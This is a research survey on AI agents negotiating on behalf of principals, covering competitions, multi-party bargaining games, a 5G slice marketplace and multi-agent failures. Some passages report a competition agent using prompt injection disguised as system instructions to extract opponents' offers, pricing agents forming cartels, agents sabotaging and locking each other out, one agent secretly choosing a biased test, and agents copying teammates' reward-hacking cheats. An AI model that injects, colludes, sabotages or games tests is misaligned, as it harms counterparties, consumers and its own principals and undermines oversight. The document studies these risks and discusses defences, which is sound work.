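A principal can choose an agent's instructions as well as its model. In a competition at MIT, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the instructions were the only difference between them. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues analysed the resulting 180,098 negotiations in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). In the main round, every agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. The contracts covered several issues, so an agent could concede on one in return for a gain on another.

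Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Overall, warm agents earned more than cold ones, produced larger joint gains and left their opponents more satisfied, because they reached agreement more often. In the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, while dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents lost much of that advantage because their talks broke down more often. Agents who failed to reach a deal scored zero in the chair sale and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

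MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal. It did well for itself and for its opponents.

Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The choice of model matters even more. GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of worthwhile deals in TERMS-Bench, so warmth could help it a lot by preventing breakdowns. A model that already closes 99% of its deals has few breakdowns left to prevent, and warmth might even cost its principal money. That would fit Anthropic's Project Swap, where telling newer models to be ruthless or cooperative made little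 difference to their scores. TERMS-Bench can't settle the question, because its simulated opponents don't walk out when someone is rude.

The overall winner, NegoMate, relied more on preparation than on tone. Its instructions were to work out its aims, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation, and to hide this reasoning from its opponent. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain, and received the second-highest satisfaction ratings from opponents. Preparation probably helped on all these measures because it let NegoMate find concessions that mattered little to its own side but a lot to the other. Many newer models already reason before they reply, so the same instructions might add less today.

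### The side that holds the money

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) tested games in which one agent held $100 and another tried to raise money from it for a good cause. Fifteen agents played both roles against one another in 1,049 games.

Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much was given away, while which agent asked for it explained only 2%. Most of the rest was variation between games with the same two agents. The shares were 22% and 4% without the three holders that gave away almost nothing and the two researcher-trained models that gave away unusually large sums. Changing the appeal from one needy person to a group in crisis made no clear difference to the amount given.

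These percentages measure how much the agents differed from one another in each role. If all fifteen holders had been equally firm, the holder's identity would have explained none of the variation, even though holders would still have decided whether to pay. For someone choosing among these agents, how well an agent resists requests matters more than how well it makes them.

Holders that most often refused the first request tended to lose the least over the whole game. When a holder's first gift was $5 or less, it went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50. Twenty trial requests were enough to rank the agents almost as accurately as the full tournament.

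Training greatly changed how much money the holder lost. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading. Its average loss as a holder rose from 12% of the money to 84%. They then trained an even smaller model on 842 refusals by two of the best holders, and its loss fell from 95% to 1%, although they tested it against only two askers. A company that trains its sales agent to persuade could therefore make it worse at resisting requests for refunds, and the company wouldn't discover this by testing the agent's sales skills.

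Unlike in most bargaining, the holder in this game gets nothing in return for its money, so refusing everything is a perfect strategy. At the loading bay, the parcel firm holds the slot that the café wants. If the firm's delegate refused every request, it would never give up the slot for too little, but the firm would lose its share of the £10 surplus every morning.

### Capability, position, training or instructions?

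Claude Opus 4.6 won the largest share of surplus in TERMS-Bench, but in the fundraising game it gave away 30% of its money, more than ten of the other fourteen agents did. These results may be compatible, since a person can haggle hard over a car and still give generously to charity. The holder's instructions described the $100 as its own lottery win and allowed it to donate if that seemed reasonable, as long as it put keeping the money first. The result would be more worrying if a model were just as generous with its principal's money, but the game didn't test this because the holder had no principal.

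In ordinary bargaining over a price, model capability seems to matter most. Stronger models generally got better terms in the studies by Zhu, Ríos and Zhang and their colleagues, which used very different methods. Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, but every agent there used the same weak model, so differences in capability could not affect the results. Training can outweigh capability when it changes a basic habit such as refusing, as it did with Qwen3-8B.

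How much a better model helps depends on which side it negotiates for. In the consumer study, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by as much as 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. This resembles the fundraising result, since a seller also holds something the other side wants. On this evidence, the parcel firm has more to lose from a weak delegate than the café does. That might change if the café could get an early slot elsewhere, because its delegate could then credibly threaten to leave.

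None of the studies varied capability, position, training and instructions together, so their results can't be used to rank these factors in general. The consumer study, the MIT competition and the anchoring experiments used models that their makers have replaced. TERMS-Bench and the fundraising game included 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which newer ones have also overtaken. The exact percentages will date quickly, but the advantage of having a stronger model than the other side may last longer, because it has appeared in each generation so far.

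### Manipulating the other side's delegate

A delegate can also get a better deal by tricking the opposing delegate into working against the principal it represents. In the MIT competition, an agent named Inject+Voss sent its opponents a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. According to MIT Sloan, Inject+Voss used the message to ask for each opponent's planned offers, including its best and final one, with a promise that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. When an opponent later offered worse terms than it had disclosed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept them. Inject+Voss became one of the competition's best agents at claiming value.

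This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. A language model receives both its principal's mandate and its opponent's messages as text, so it may obey the wrong one. The planted instructions could also be in a product description, a contract or a web page that the delegate consults during the talks.

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% of agents for opponent satisfaction. That lowered its competition score, but it might not have mattered in a single real sale. At the loading bay, where the same businesses meet every morning, the parcel firm could stop dealing with a delegate if it found out that the delegate had tricked it.

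An opponent could exploit some delegates without using hidden instructions. The buyers in the consumer study revealed their budgets because a seller asked. In TERMS-Bench, all 13 models won less surplus against opponents whose wording reflected their real attitude than against opponents who kept to neutral language, although the extra information should have helped. The difference ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly words led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle.

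The safest way to protect a secret is to keep it away from the language model. Cognizant's arbiter does this by using ordinary code to compare the two sides' limits. Alternatively, the café's delegate could pass each offer to a small program that stores the £30 limit and returns only "accept" or "continue". The program would also have to restrict repeated attempts, as Cognizant's hotel system does.

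Fixed message forms, like those that Albayaydh and Zhao tested, leave less room for disguised instructions. If delegates need to converse freely, developers can mark everything from the other side as untrusted and train the model not to follow instructions in it. They can also test the delegate before release with both simple requests for money or information and clever tricks. A delegate could alert its principal whenever an opponent tries to change its instructions, and keep the original message as evidence.

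Ordinary code should also check every payment against the mandate before it goes through. That would stop the café's delegate from paying £31 for the 8 o'clock slot, but not from telling the parcel firm that it could pay £30 and then paying that much.

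## Has the design been tried on services that many parties share?

Most experiments with AI negotiators have one buyer, one seller and one price. In a shared service, several parties must accept the same arrangement, each may care about a different part of it, and one refusal may block it. Researchers have built agents for such services since the 1990s. Two of the most complete systems, built almost thirty years apart, come from telecommunications.

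### BT's negotiating departments

ADEPT, a British research project of 1996, dealt with the routine job of telling business customers of the telephone company BT what a new network would cost. Customer service took down the request, an outside firm vetted the customer, and the legal department checked that the network would be lawful. Surveyors inspected the customer's premises if necessary, and the design division designed and priced the network. In *Using Intelligent Agents to Manage Business Processes*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues gave each department and each vetting firm its own agent. A department's agent had to negotiate a contract to get another department to do something, and could not simply order it.

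Suppose the customer service agent needs to vet a customer and has no contract for this. It asks which agents can do the job, and the agents of three vetting firms reply. It sends all three a draft contract at the same time, and they send back changes. After several rounds, it signs the acceptable version closest to what it wanted. ADEPT lets the firms propose different terms, whereas under the contract net protocol they could only have bid for the job as described.

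The contracts covered more than price. In one example, customer service could ask the design division for up to 35 costed designs, between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., at a price of 35 each. The design division had to finish each one within 320 minutes and owed a penalty of 30 for every breach. Agents made standing contracts like this for services they needed often, so later quotes required less bargaining. They hired the lawyers one job at a time, because keeping them waiting for work would have cost too much.

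BT's departments were closer to a team than to a set of delegates, because someone above them could overrule them. The design division managed the surveyors, so the surveyors' agent could propose other terms for the division's requests but couldn't refuse them. Only the vetting firms were independent principals. Jennings and colleagues also simplified the real process, which had 38 tasks and 9 decision points, and they gave no figures on whether the agents produced quotes faster or more cheaply than BT's staff.

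### A marketplace for mobile networks

A mobile network is a better test because its users really are separate companies. An operator can divide one network into "slices" for different customers, and the slices compete for the same radio capacity. *Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketplace in which each customer has a language-model agent that bargains for its slice.

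The main test had three invented customers. Media-Flex streams video to an airport lounge and wants as much data capacity as possible. Factory-Ops controls robots, so its signals have to arrive within a few milliseconds. IoT-Sense connects city sensors and wants the lowest cost. A fourth agent, the mediator, works for the network's owner. It had instructions to balance the customers' interests but give priority to saving energy, so it wasn't entirely neutral.

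The customers state their goals in ordinary language, and their agents turn these into numerical limits. The offers come from a central optimiser, which starts with 60 possible ways to divide bandwidth, computing, transmission power and storage among the slices. Over 80 rounds it combines and randomly alters them, throws out any that break a customer's limits, and favours those that do well on total data capacity, delay, cost and energy use. It usually ends up with 20 to 40 divisions that are Pareto-optimal, meaning it found no other division that improves one of these totals without worsening another. Three of these divisions become the offers, and the agents discuss them until they all accept the same one.

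Because the optimiser works with totals, it can discard a division that all three customers would have preferred. It also left them very little to negotiate about. These were the offers in the first phase of the test, measured by what each party said it wanted most:

| | Offer 1 | Offer 2 (chosen) | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media-Flex: data capacity | 60.72 Mbps | 60.02 Mbps | 60.06 Mbps |
| Factory-Ops: delay | 1.49 ms | 1.48 ms | 1.48 ms |
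| IoT-Sense: cost | €2.19 | €2.19 | €1.64 |
| Network owner: energy use | 26.16 W | 22.84 W | 28.22 W |

The agents agreed on Offer 2 in a single round, which Chatzistefanidis and colleagues present as a success. But the offers differed by only about 1% in Media-Flex's capacity and a hundredth of a millisecond in Factory-Ops's delay. Offer 2 was the worst of the three for Media-Flex's main aim, and each of the other customers had another offer that was at least as good. Only the network's owner had a clear reason to prefer it. Media-Flex's agent gave up so little that accepting was probably sensible, but the test provides little evidence of how well it would have defended Media-Flex's interests if the offers had been far apart.

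Agoran also borrows the separation of powers from government. Its legislative branch looks up regulations and contracts to check whether an offer is legal. The executive branch tracks the state of the network and puts the agreement into effect. The judicial branch reads the agents' messages for signs of manipulation. It can warn an agent, penalize it by temporarily reducing its influence, or reward it with more bargaining power in future.

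In a separate test of the legislative branch, a small language model correctly answered all 50 questions about American radio rules when it could search the documents, but only 8% of them when it couldn't. The judicial branch has a harder job because it must distinguish hostile agents from delegates that bargain stubbornly but do nothing wrong. In a test that mixed messages from hostile agents with messages from merely disagreeable ones, it caught 230 of the 270 hostile messages but also flagged 12 of the 180 others. Its warnings brought hostile agents' proposals about 20% closer to the group's position.

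Each agent also gets a trust score, which decides whether its message goes out. Most of the score depends on whether the agent's figures are accurate, but 5% depends on whether it agrees with the mediator, which slightly penalizes delegates that use their right to refuse. The model that reached agreement fastest was a very small one that the researchers had trained on GPT-4.1's negotiations. It got full marks for its choice of offers but had the lowest trust score because so much of what it said was wrong.

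### What Agoran gained

The researchers ran the test on a real but small network, a private 5G site where three devices shared 133.7 megabits per second. They reproduced signal patterns recorded from moving vehicles. The test began with a good signal, followed by a weak one and then a shutdown to save energy. In the last phase the signal was good again, but Media-Flex and Factory-Ops had swapped needs, so Media-Flex now needed short delays for augmented-reality gaming and Factory-Ops needed capacity to upload its records.

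Chatzistefanidis and colleagues compared Agoran with a fixed plan. They report 73% less delay, 8.3% less use of radio resources, and a gain in data capacity that they give as 37% in one place and up to 66% in another. The 73% and the 66% both come from the swap:

| | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Media-Flex | 60 Mbps, 5.7 ms delay | 38 Mbps, 1.5 ms delay |
| Factory-Ops | 35 Mbps, 1.5 ms delay | 58 Mbps, 5.7 ms delay |
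| IoT-Sense | 38 Mbps, 5.5 ms delay | 38 Mbps, 5.5 ms delay |

Media-Flex's delay fell by 73%, but it lost over a third of its capacity. Factory-Ops gained 66% more capacity, but its delay almost quadrupled. The network's total capacity barely changed. The swap was still worth making, since both customers got what they needed at the time. But any system that updated the plan when the customers' needs changed could have achieved much the same result, even without negotiation.

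The agreements also met every customer's requirements in every phase, partly because the scenario relaxed the requirements when the signal weakened. Media-Flex's minimum, for example, dropped from 60 to 10 megabits per second.

Chatzistefanidis and colleagues acknowledge that a single site with three slices can't reveal the problems that thousands of agents might cause. Larger trials are still modest. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) tested a message exchange with up to 12 personal agents and found that it remained stable in runs of up to 12 hours.

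### Six parties and 720 possible deals

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues made agents find a deal themselves instead of choosing one from a short list. In their game, adapted from a classroom exercise, a company wants to build a project such as an airport. It negotiates with five other parties, such as environmentalists and the body that provides the budget, over five issues, including location and funding.

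Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Every party has a secret score sheet worth up to 100 points and a minimum score it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimum. The company and the budget holder must be among them, so each has a veto. Only 55 of the 720 deals pass, and only 12 satisfy all six parties. After 24 turns of discussion, the company makes a final proposal.

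GPT-4, the best model in the original test, reached a passing deal in 81% of games and one that satisfied everyone in 33%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 20% and 8%. When only the company's agent used GPT-3.5 and the others used GPT-4, the success rate was 50%, so one weak delegate in a leading role could prevent a deal. GPT-4's success rate also fell, to 30%, when the researchers raised the parties' minimums until only 17 deals could pass.

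A different procedure might have prevented many failures. In every GPT-4 game with the original minimums, the company proposed at least one deal that would have passed, but in about a fifth of those games its final proposal failed. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations among several parties, makes the first proposal to pass final. That rule would avoid this problem, but it also stops the parties from looking for a better deal.

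Newer models do better at the original game. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested two open models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. One succeeded in 90% of games and satisfied all six parties in 65%. The figures for the other were 95% and 55%. Both models are well behind today's best, for which the game would probably be easy.

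A program with no language model also did well. Each party in turn took an earlier proposal and changed it in its own favor, one issue at a time, until it reached its own minimum. This produced a passing deal in 63% of games and satisfied all six parties in 47%, which is more often than GPT-4 did. The method leaves plenty for the others because each party stops at its minimum, but few principals would want a delegate that stops there.

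The game isn't a reliable way to rank models. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of the original games but in none of the games with a different set of parties and scores. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80% of those. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also point out that every version of the game was about a construction project.

### When one party is greedy or hostile

Both groups of researchers also changed some agents' instructions to make them greedy or have them sabotage the negotiation. A greedy agent tried to get as many points as possible while still reaching a deal. A saboteur tried to prevent a deal by pushing for proposals that would isolate one of the other parties.

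| Share of games with a passing deal | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone willing to compromise | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One greedy party without a veto | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Greedy company | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Everyone greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur that picks its own victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

A greedy company lowered the success rate with all three models, which makes sense because the company has a veto and makes the final proposal. The results conflict when the greedy party has no veto. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have responded to its demands by conceding earlier. However, they ran only 20 games of each kind, so GPT-4o mini's rise from 55% to 80% means 16 deals instead of 11, which could be due to chance.

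A saboteur can do harm even when it fails to stop a deal. In the GPT-4 games, the saboteur's assigned victim got a lower score in the final deal, and the attack worked best when the saboteur wanted the same things as the two parties with vetoes. Requiring only five of the six parties to agree stops one holdout from blocking a deal, but it also lets five parties agree at the sixth's expense. At the loading bay, the others can't do this to the clinic as long as nobody can take its slot without its consent.

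In real negotiations, an authority often decides if the parties can't agree. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) simulates a negotiation in which a financial regulator brings together two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group to discuss limits on banks' trading. If they don't agree within 15 turns, the regulator's own decision applies, so a bank that expects a lenient decision has a reason to stall. A negotiation also counts as a failure if the parties' proposals converge but nobody formally accepts one.

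### Proposals for authors and power grids

Copyright licensing would involve far more parties than any of these experiments. AI companies and rights holders had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, but individual authors receive little of the money, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). The paper proposes giving each author an agent that licenses their work. A novelist might let researchers analyse her books for free and charge 10 cents for a commercial use. An AI company's software would have to request access from her agent, and the two could settle the terms in a fraction of a second. The scheme wouldn't need a change in copyright law.

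Jurcys and Fenwick expect some of these negotiations to fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. If a dozen companies ask for the same book at once, Alice's agent may conclude that demand is high and raise the price until they all leave. That would be a mistake, because the book, unlike the 8 o'clock slot, can be licensed to all twelve.

In another example, Alice's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two. People would probably notice the mismatch and talk it through, and agents built on current language models might too. Jurcys and Fenwick are thinking of agents that follow their rules exactly, and they worry that one bad rule could spoil thousands of negotiations before anyone noticed. They also describe two co-authors whose agents give opposite answers to the same request. Better coordination would help if the conflicting answers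 were accidental, but the co-authors may simply disagree.

Alice's weak bargaining position may be a bigger problem. Jurcys and Fenwick accept that a single work often adds almost nothing to a model trained on an enormous collection. The company would lose very little by leaving her book out, so even a skilful agent can't do much for her. She would have more leverage if a company wanted to quote from her new book in its answers and couldn't get the text without asking.

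Power grids are another candidate. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical electric car whose software limits charging to protect the battery, while the charger's software is set to charge fast when electricity is cheap. Li and colleagues argue that agents in such systems should be able to revise their own goals as they learn what others expect of them. This might make agreement easier, but a delegate that revises its goals is no longer following the mandate its principal gave it. Li and colleagues discuss the idea through imagined cases and haven't tested it.

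### Delegates against a central optimiser

No published study appears to have run the same shared service once with rival delegates and once with a central AI that has to get its information from the same parties, though a few come close.

Some tests compare agents' results with a calculated best answer. *CalBench* (2026) has agents arrange meetings without seeing one another's calendars, then compares their schedule with the best one that a planner with every calendar could produce. In Albayaydh and Zhao's game, three agents divide five tasks, and a standard algorithm can find the best division. In the six-party game, a computer with all the score sheets could check the 720 deals and always pick one of the 12 that satisfy everyone. These comparisons assume that the central system has true information, but a party in the six-party game could get a better deal by overstating its minimum.

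Other studies compare decisions made by a group of agents with those made by one language model, but the agents are all on the same side. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots that planned their work among themselves consistently did better than robots under a single central planner. The planner had to consider too many things at once, and in one case its mistaken estimate of progress left all the robots idle. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) has three agents divide ten tasks and compares them with one model that has all their information and decides alone. None of these agents has a reason to mislead a planner. If splitting up the work helps, a central AI made up of many agents could split it up too.

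Researchers have also tested the central design. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), one language model hands out tasks to a group of recipients and has to balance efficiency against fairness. The recipients have no delegates and can't bargain over what they get.

Agoran would be a convenient place to run the missing comparison because it already contains a central optimiser. The researchers could let a fixed rule choose among the three offers and see whether the customers ended up worse off. In the first phase, a rule that always took the offer with the lowest energy use would have left them no worse off, because it would have chosen Offer 2, as the agents did.

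## What can go wrong when many delegates interact?

Suppose the owner of the loading bay scraps the bookings and auctions the three slots every morning. Each of the three businesses tells its delegate to get a slot as cheaply as possible. After a week, the delegates notice that there is a slot for each of them and that outbidding one another only raises the price, so each starts offering £1 for a different slot. Every delegate has done what its business asked, and the businesses are delighted, but the owner has lost most of the bay's income.

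The owner's loss is an externality, an effect of a deal on someone who isn't party to it. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of agents' bargains, even though people authorise each bargain their own agents make. Those prices and terms still limit what anyone can agree to.

### Prices that nobody agreed

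The delegates at the auction colluded as buyers, but researchers have mostly studied collusion between sellers, who collude to keep prices high. In the Bertrand model of price competition, several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. A seller that charges more than cost can lose every customer to a rival that charges a penny less, so the price should fall to cost.

Repeated interaction can stop sellers from undercutting each other. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and split a profit of £1 in every round. A seller that undercuts the others takes almost the whole £1 once, but the price war that follows leaves everyone with no profit. If profit in the next round is worth δ times as much as profit now, keeping the high price is worth 1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = 1/(n(1 − δ)) pounds to each seller. This is at least the £1 that undercutting could bring when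 δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight. Agents can change their prices every few seconds, so profit in the next round is worth nearly as much as profit now, and even eight agents could keep prices high.

The formula shows that collusion can be profitable, but not that software will learn to collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and co-authors let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program estimated by trial and error how profitable each price was, given the sellers' last prices. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

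*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier pricing programs were hard to use in real markets because they often needed long training and competitors might exploit them. Language models can start setting prices from a few lines of instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that these models arrived at high prices, and that small, harmless-looking changes to the instructions affected how high the prices were. A shopkeeper could therefore charge a cartel's price without intending to. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply and ended up dividing the market between them.

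Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a newer test in which three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny when they had no direct channel, by reading the public listings. Banning private messages between delegates wouldn't be enough to prevent price coordination, because sellers can coordinate through the public listings that customers need.

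Agreements between delegates don't always last. In July 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, had models operate competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. According to Vending Times (2026), Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

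The models' instructions may have made these cartels less stable than real ones. Each model had to make more money than the others, so an equal share of a cartel's profits wouldn't have counted as success, though it might satisfy a real firm.

Collusion also did not clearly raise profits. Press reports gave Opus 5's winning balance as $11,182, but according to Andon Labs' own figures, it averaged that amount when it ran a machine alone, with no rivals to collude with. Sol won the competition, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds over the six games, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5.

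By September the behaviour had changed. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and its rivals, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. All three still lied to suppliers. Whether sellers collude may therefore depend on which version of a model they use.

These simulations are good evidence that agents can settle on a high price without a person telling them to. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real market, where new sellers can enter, competition authorities can investigate, and customers may have their own delegates shopping around. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson also says it's unclear whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment.

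A central AI that set every seller's price could charge what a monopolist would without colluding, unless its instructions forbade it. Separate ownership at least allows one seller to undercut the rest, but it gives sellers no reason to correct a delegate that colludes, because they benefit from the high price their customers pay.

### Agents with incompatible orders

Delegates can also come into conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model control of one machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

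With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and disguised their own, and in many runs one agent won by locking the others out. Their instructions didn't mention sabotage. Each agent was trying to finish a reasonable task, and the other two kept undoing its work.

The newer models reached truces more often, meaning all three agents agreed on how to resolve the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours, while Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two. But the more capable models didn't always behave better before reaching a truce. Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating with them.

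In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to intervene. Handing a decision back to a person is called escalation, and it only helps if somebody answers. In Andon Labs' simulation, agents could email the management, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody ever stepped in.

A truce may also be a bad result for a delegate's principal. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two lost, accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. This was far better than sabotage, but if those users had been rival businesses, two delegates would have given up everything their principals wanted because of a contest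 that neither principal had approved.

A central AI would have received all three orders and could have spotted the contradiction before starting work, but it would still have had to disappoint two people.

Because each business normally controls its own account, the café's delegate couldn't lock the parcel firm out the way Anthropic's agents did on their shared machine. But the three businesses have no shared manager to choose between conflicting orders, as three colleagues probably would. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the problem isn't confined to the laboratory. The 98% figure is less likely to hold for real delegates, because they will often run on different companies' models, and each may read the others' peace offers differently.

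### Habits that no agent started with

Agents that deal with one another repeatedly also develop customs. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game played by 24 copies of a language model. At each step, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings but weren't told that they belonged to a larger group.

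Even so, the whole group ended up using one letter, and with every model except the oldest, this took only about 15 rounds. All ten letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often over many runs, but some won much more often than others. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had shown no significant preference among the ten when it chose without any history.

To find the cause, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, such as M and Q. Agents almost always kept their letter if it matched their first partner's and switched if it didn't. A bias toward one letter appeared at the third meeting. After one sequence of two failed meetings, agents chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that sequence, they chose Q only 45% of the time. A slight tendency like this makes one letter match more often, and each match makes it more popular.

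Testing the agents one at a time before the game would not have revealed the bias. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, on the risks of multi-agent systems, criticizes developers more broadly for testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact.

A custom can be useful and still disadvantage someone. Suppose the loading bay's delegates get used to settling all swaps by six in the evening. This suits the café and the parcel firm, but the clinic sometimes learns at seven in the morning that its vaccines need an early slot. By then the other delegates may no longer take its request seriously, even though no business told its delegate to ignore late requests.

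A central AI can be biased too, but its operator can test for the bias directly and correct it in one place. When delegates have separate owners, nobody can reset them all, though one company may still have a lot of influence over them. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the losing letter, and once there were enough, the whole group switched to it. A firm that supplied many of a market's delegates might change the market's customs in the same way, on purpose or through a routine update.

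The experiment is a weak guide to how quickly this would happen in a market. Each group consisted of copies of one model, the models are now old, and no agent had a reason to prefer one letter over another. Businesses care about deadlines and prices, so a custom that costs the clinic money should meet more resistance than the letter M did.

Delegates that agree too readily can also overlook information that only one of them has. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as which of two properties to buy. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while those favoring the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This result clearly favors central decision-making, but the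 agents all had the same goal. Rival businesses might not give a central AI the facts it needs.

### Cheating that spreads

Some habits involve breaking the rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which agents wrote code that had to pass several tests. One test was faulty, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

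When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
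|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more than the reviewer's rejections. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds later if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

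These agents were teammates working on the same kind of problem, which limits how far the results apply to delegates. The café's delegate has no reason to treat the parcel firm's conduct as its own team's standard, and it might gain by reporting cheating. But the spread seems to come partly from agents learning a method that works, and a rival's method can work just as well. Principals can use a shared log of deals to check who agreed to what, but every delegate would also see from it that a false claim about an urgent delivery had won the 8 o'clock slot.

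Centralising the decision wouldn't remove the problem, because a central AI made up of many agents would resemble Vaid's teams more closely than a group of rival delegates does. Separate owners can at least choose different models, and a few delegates that behaved like Opus 5.5 could provide the warnings. Vaid's evidence, from more than 20,000 agents, is strong for these coding tasks but doesn't cover bargaining. The effect was also limited within coding, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

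### The same choice at the same time

Copies of one model often make the same choice even without seeing what the others do. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started building a game together, 18 gave their part of the project the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

Two tests give some idea of how much shopping agents vary. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* showed three Claude models the same 20 bags of coffee, 50 times each. Opus 5 picked the same medium roast 48 times, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured a dark roast. But agents from different companies can also make the same choices. *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports tests of Muse, Dots, Instinct and Grok Bot. If one agent picked a product, there was a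 73% chance that at least one other did too, and in nearly a quarter of cases all four had the same first choice.

More detailed requests changed the results. The agents picked the cheaper of two hairdryers in 91% of cases, but when told that the user had fine or colour-treated hair, they picked the more expensive one in 51%. Delegates with vague mandates will probably behave alike because they fall back on their models' defaults, so a principal who explains its unusual needs makes the whole market a little more varied.

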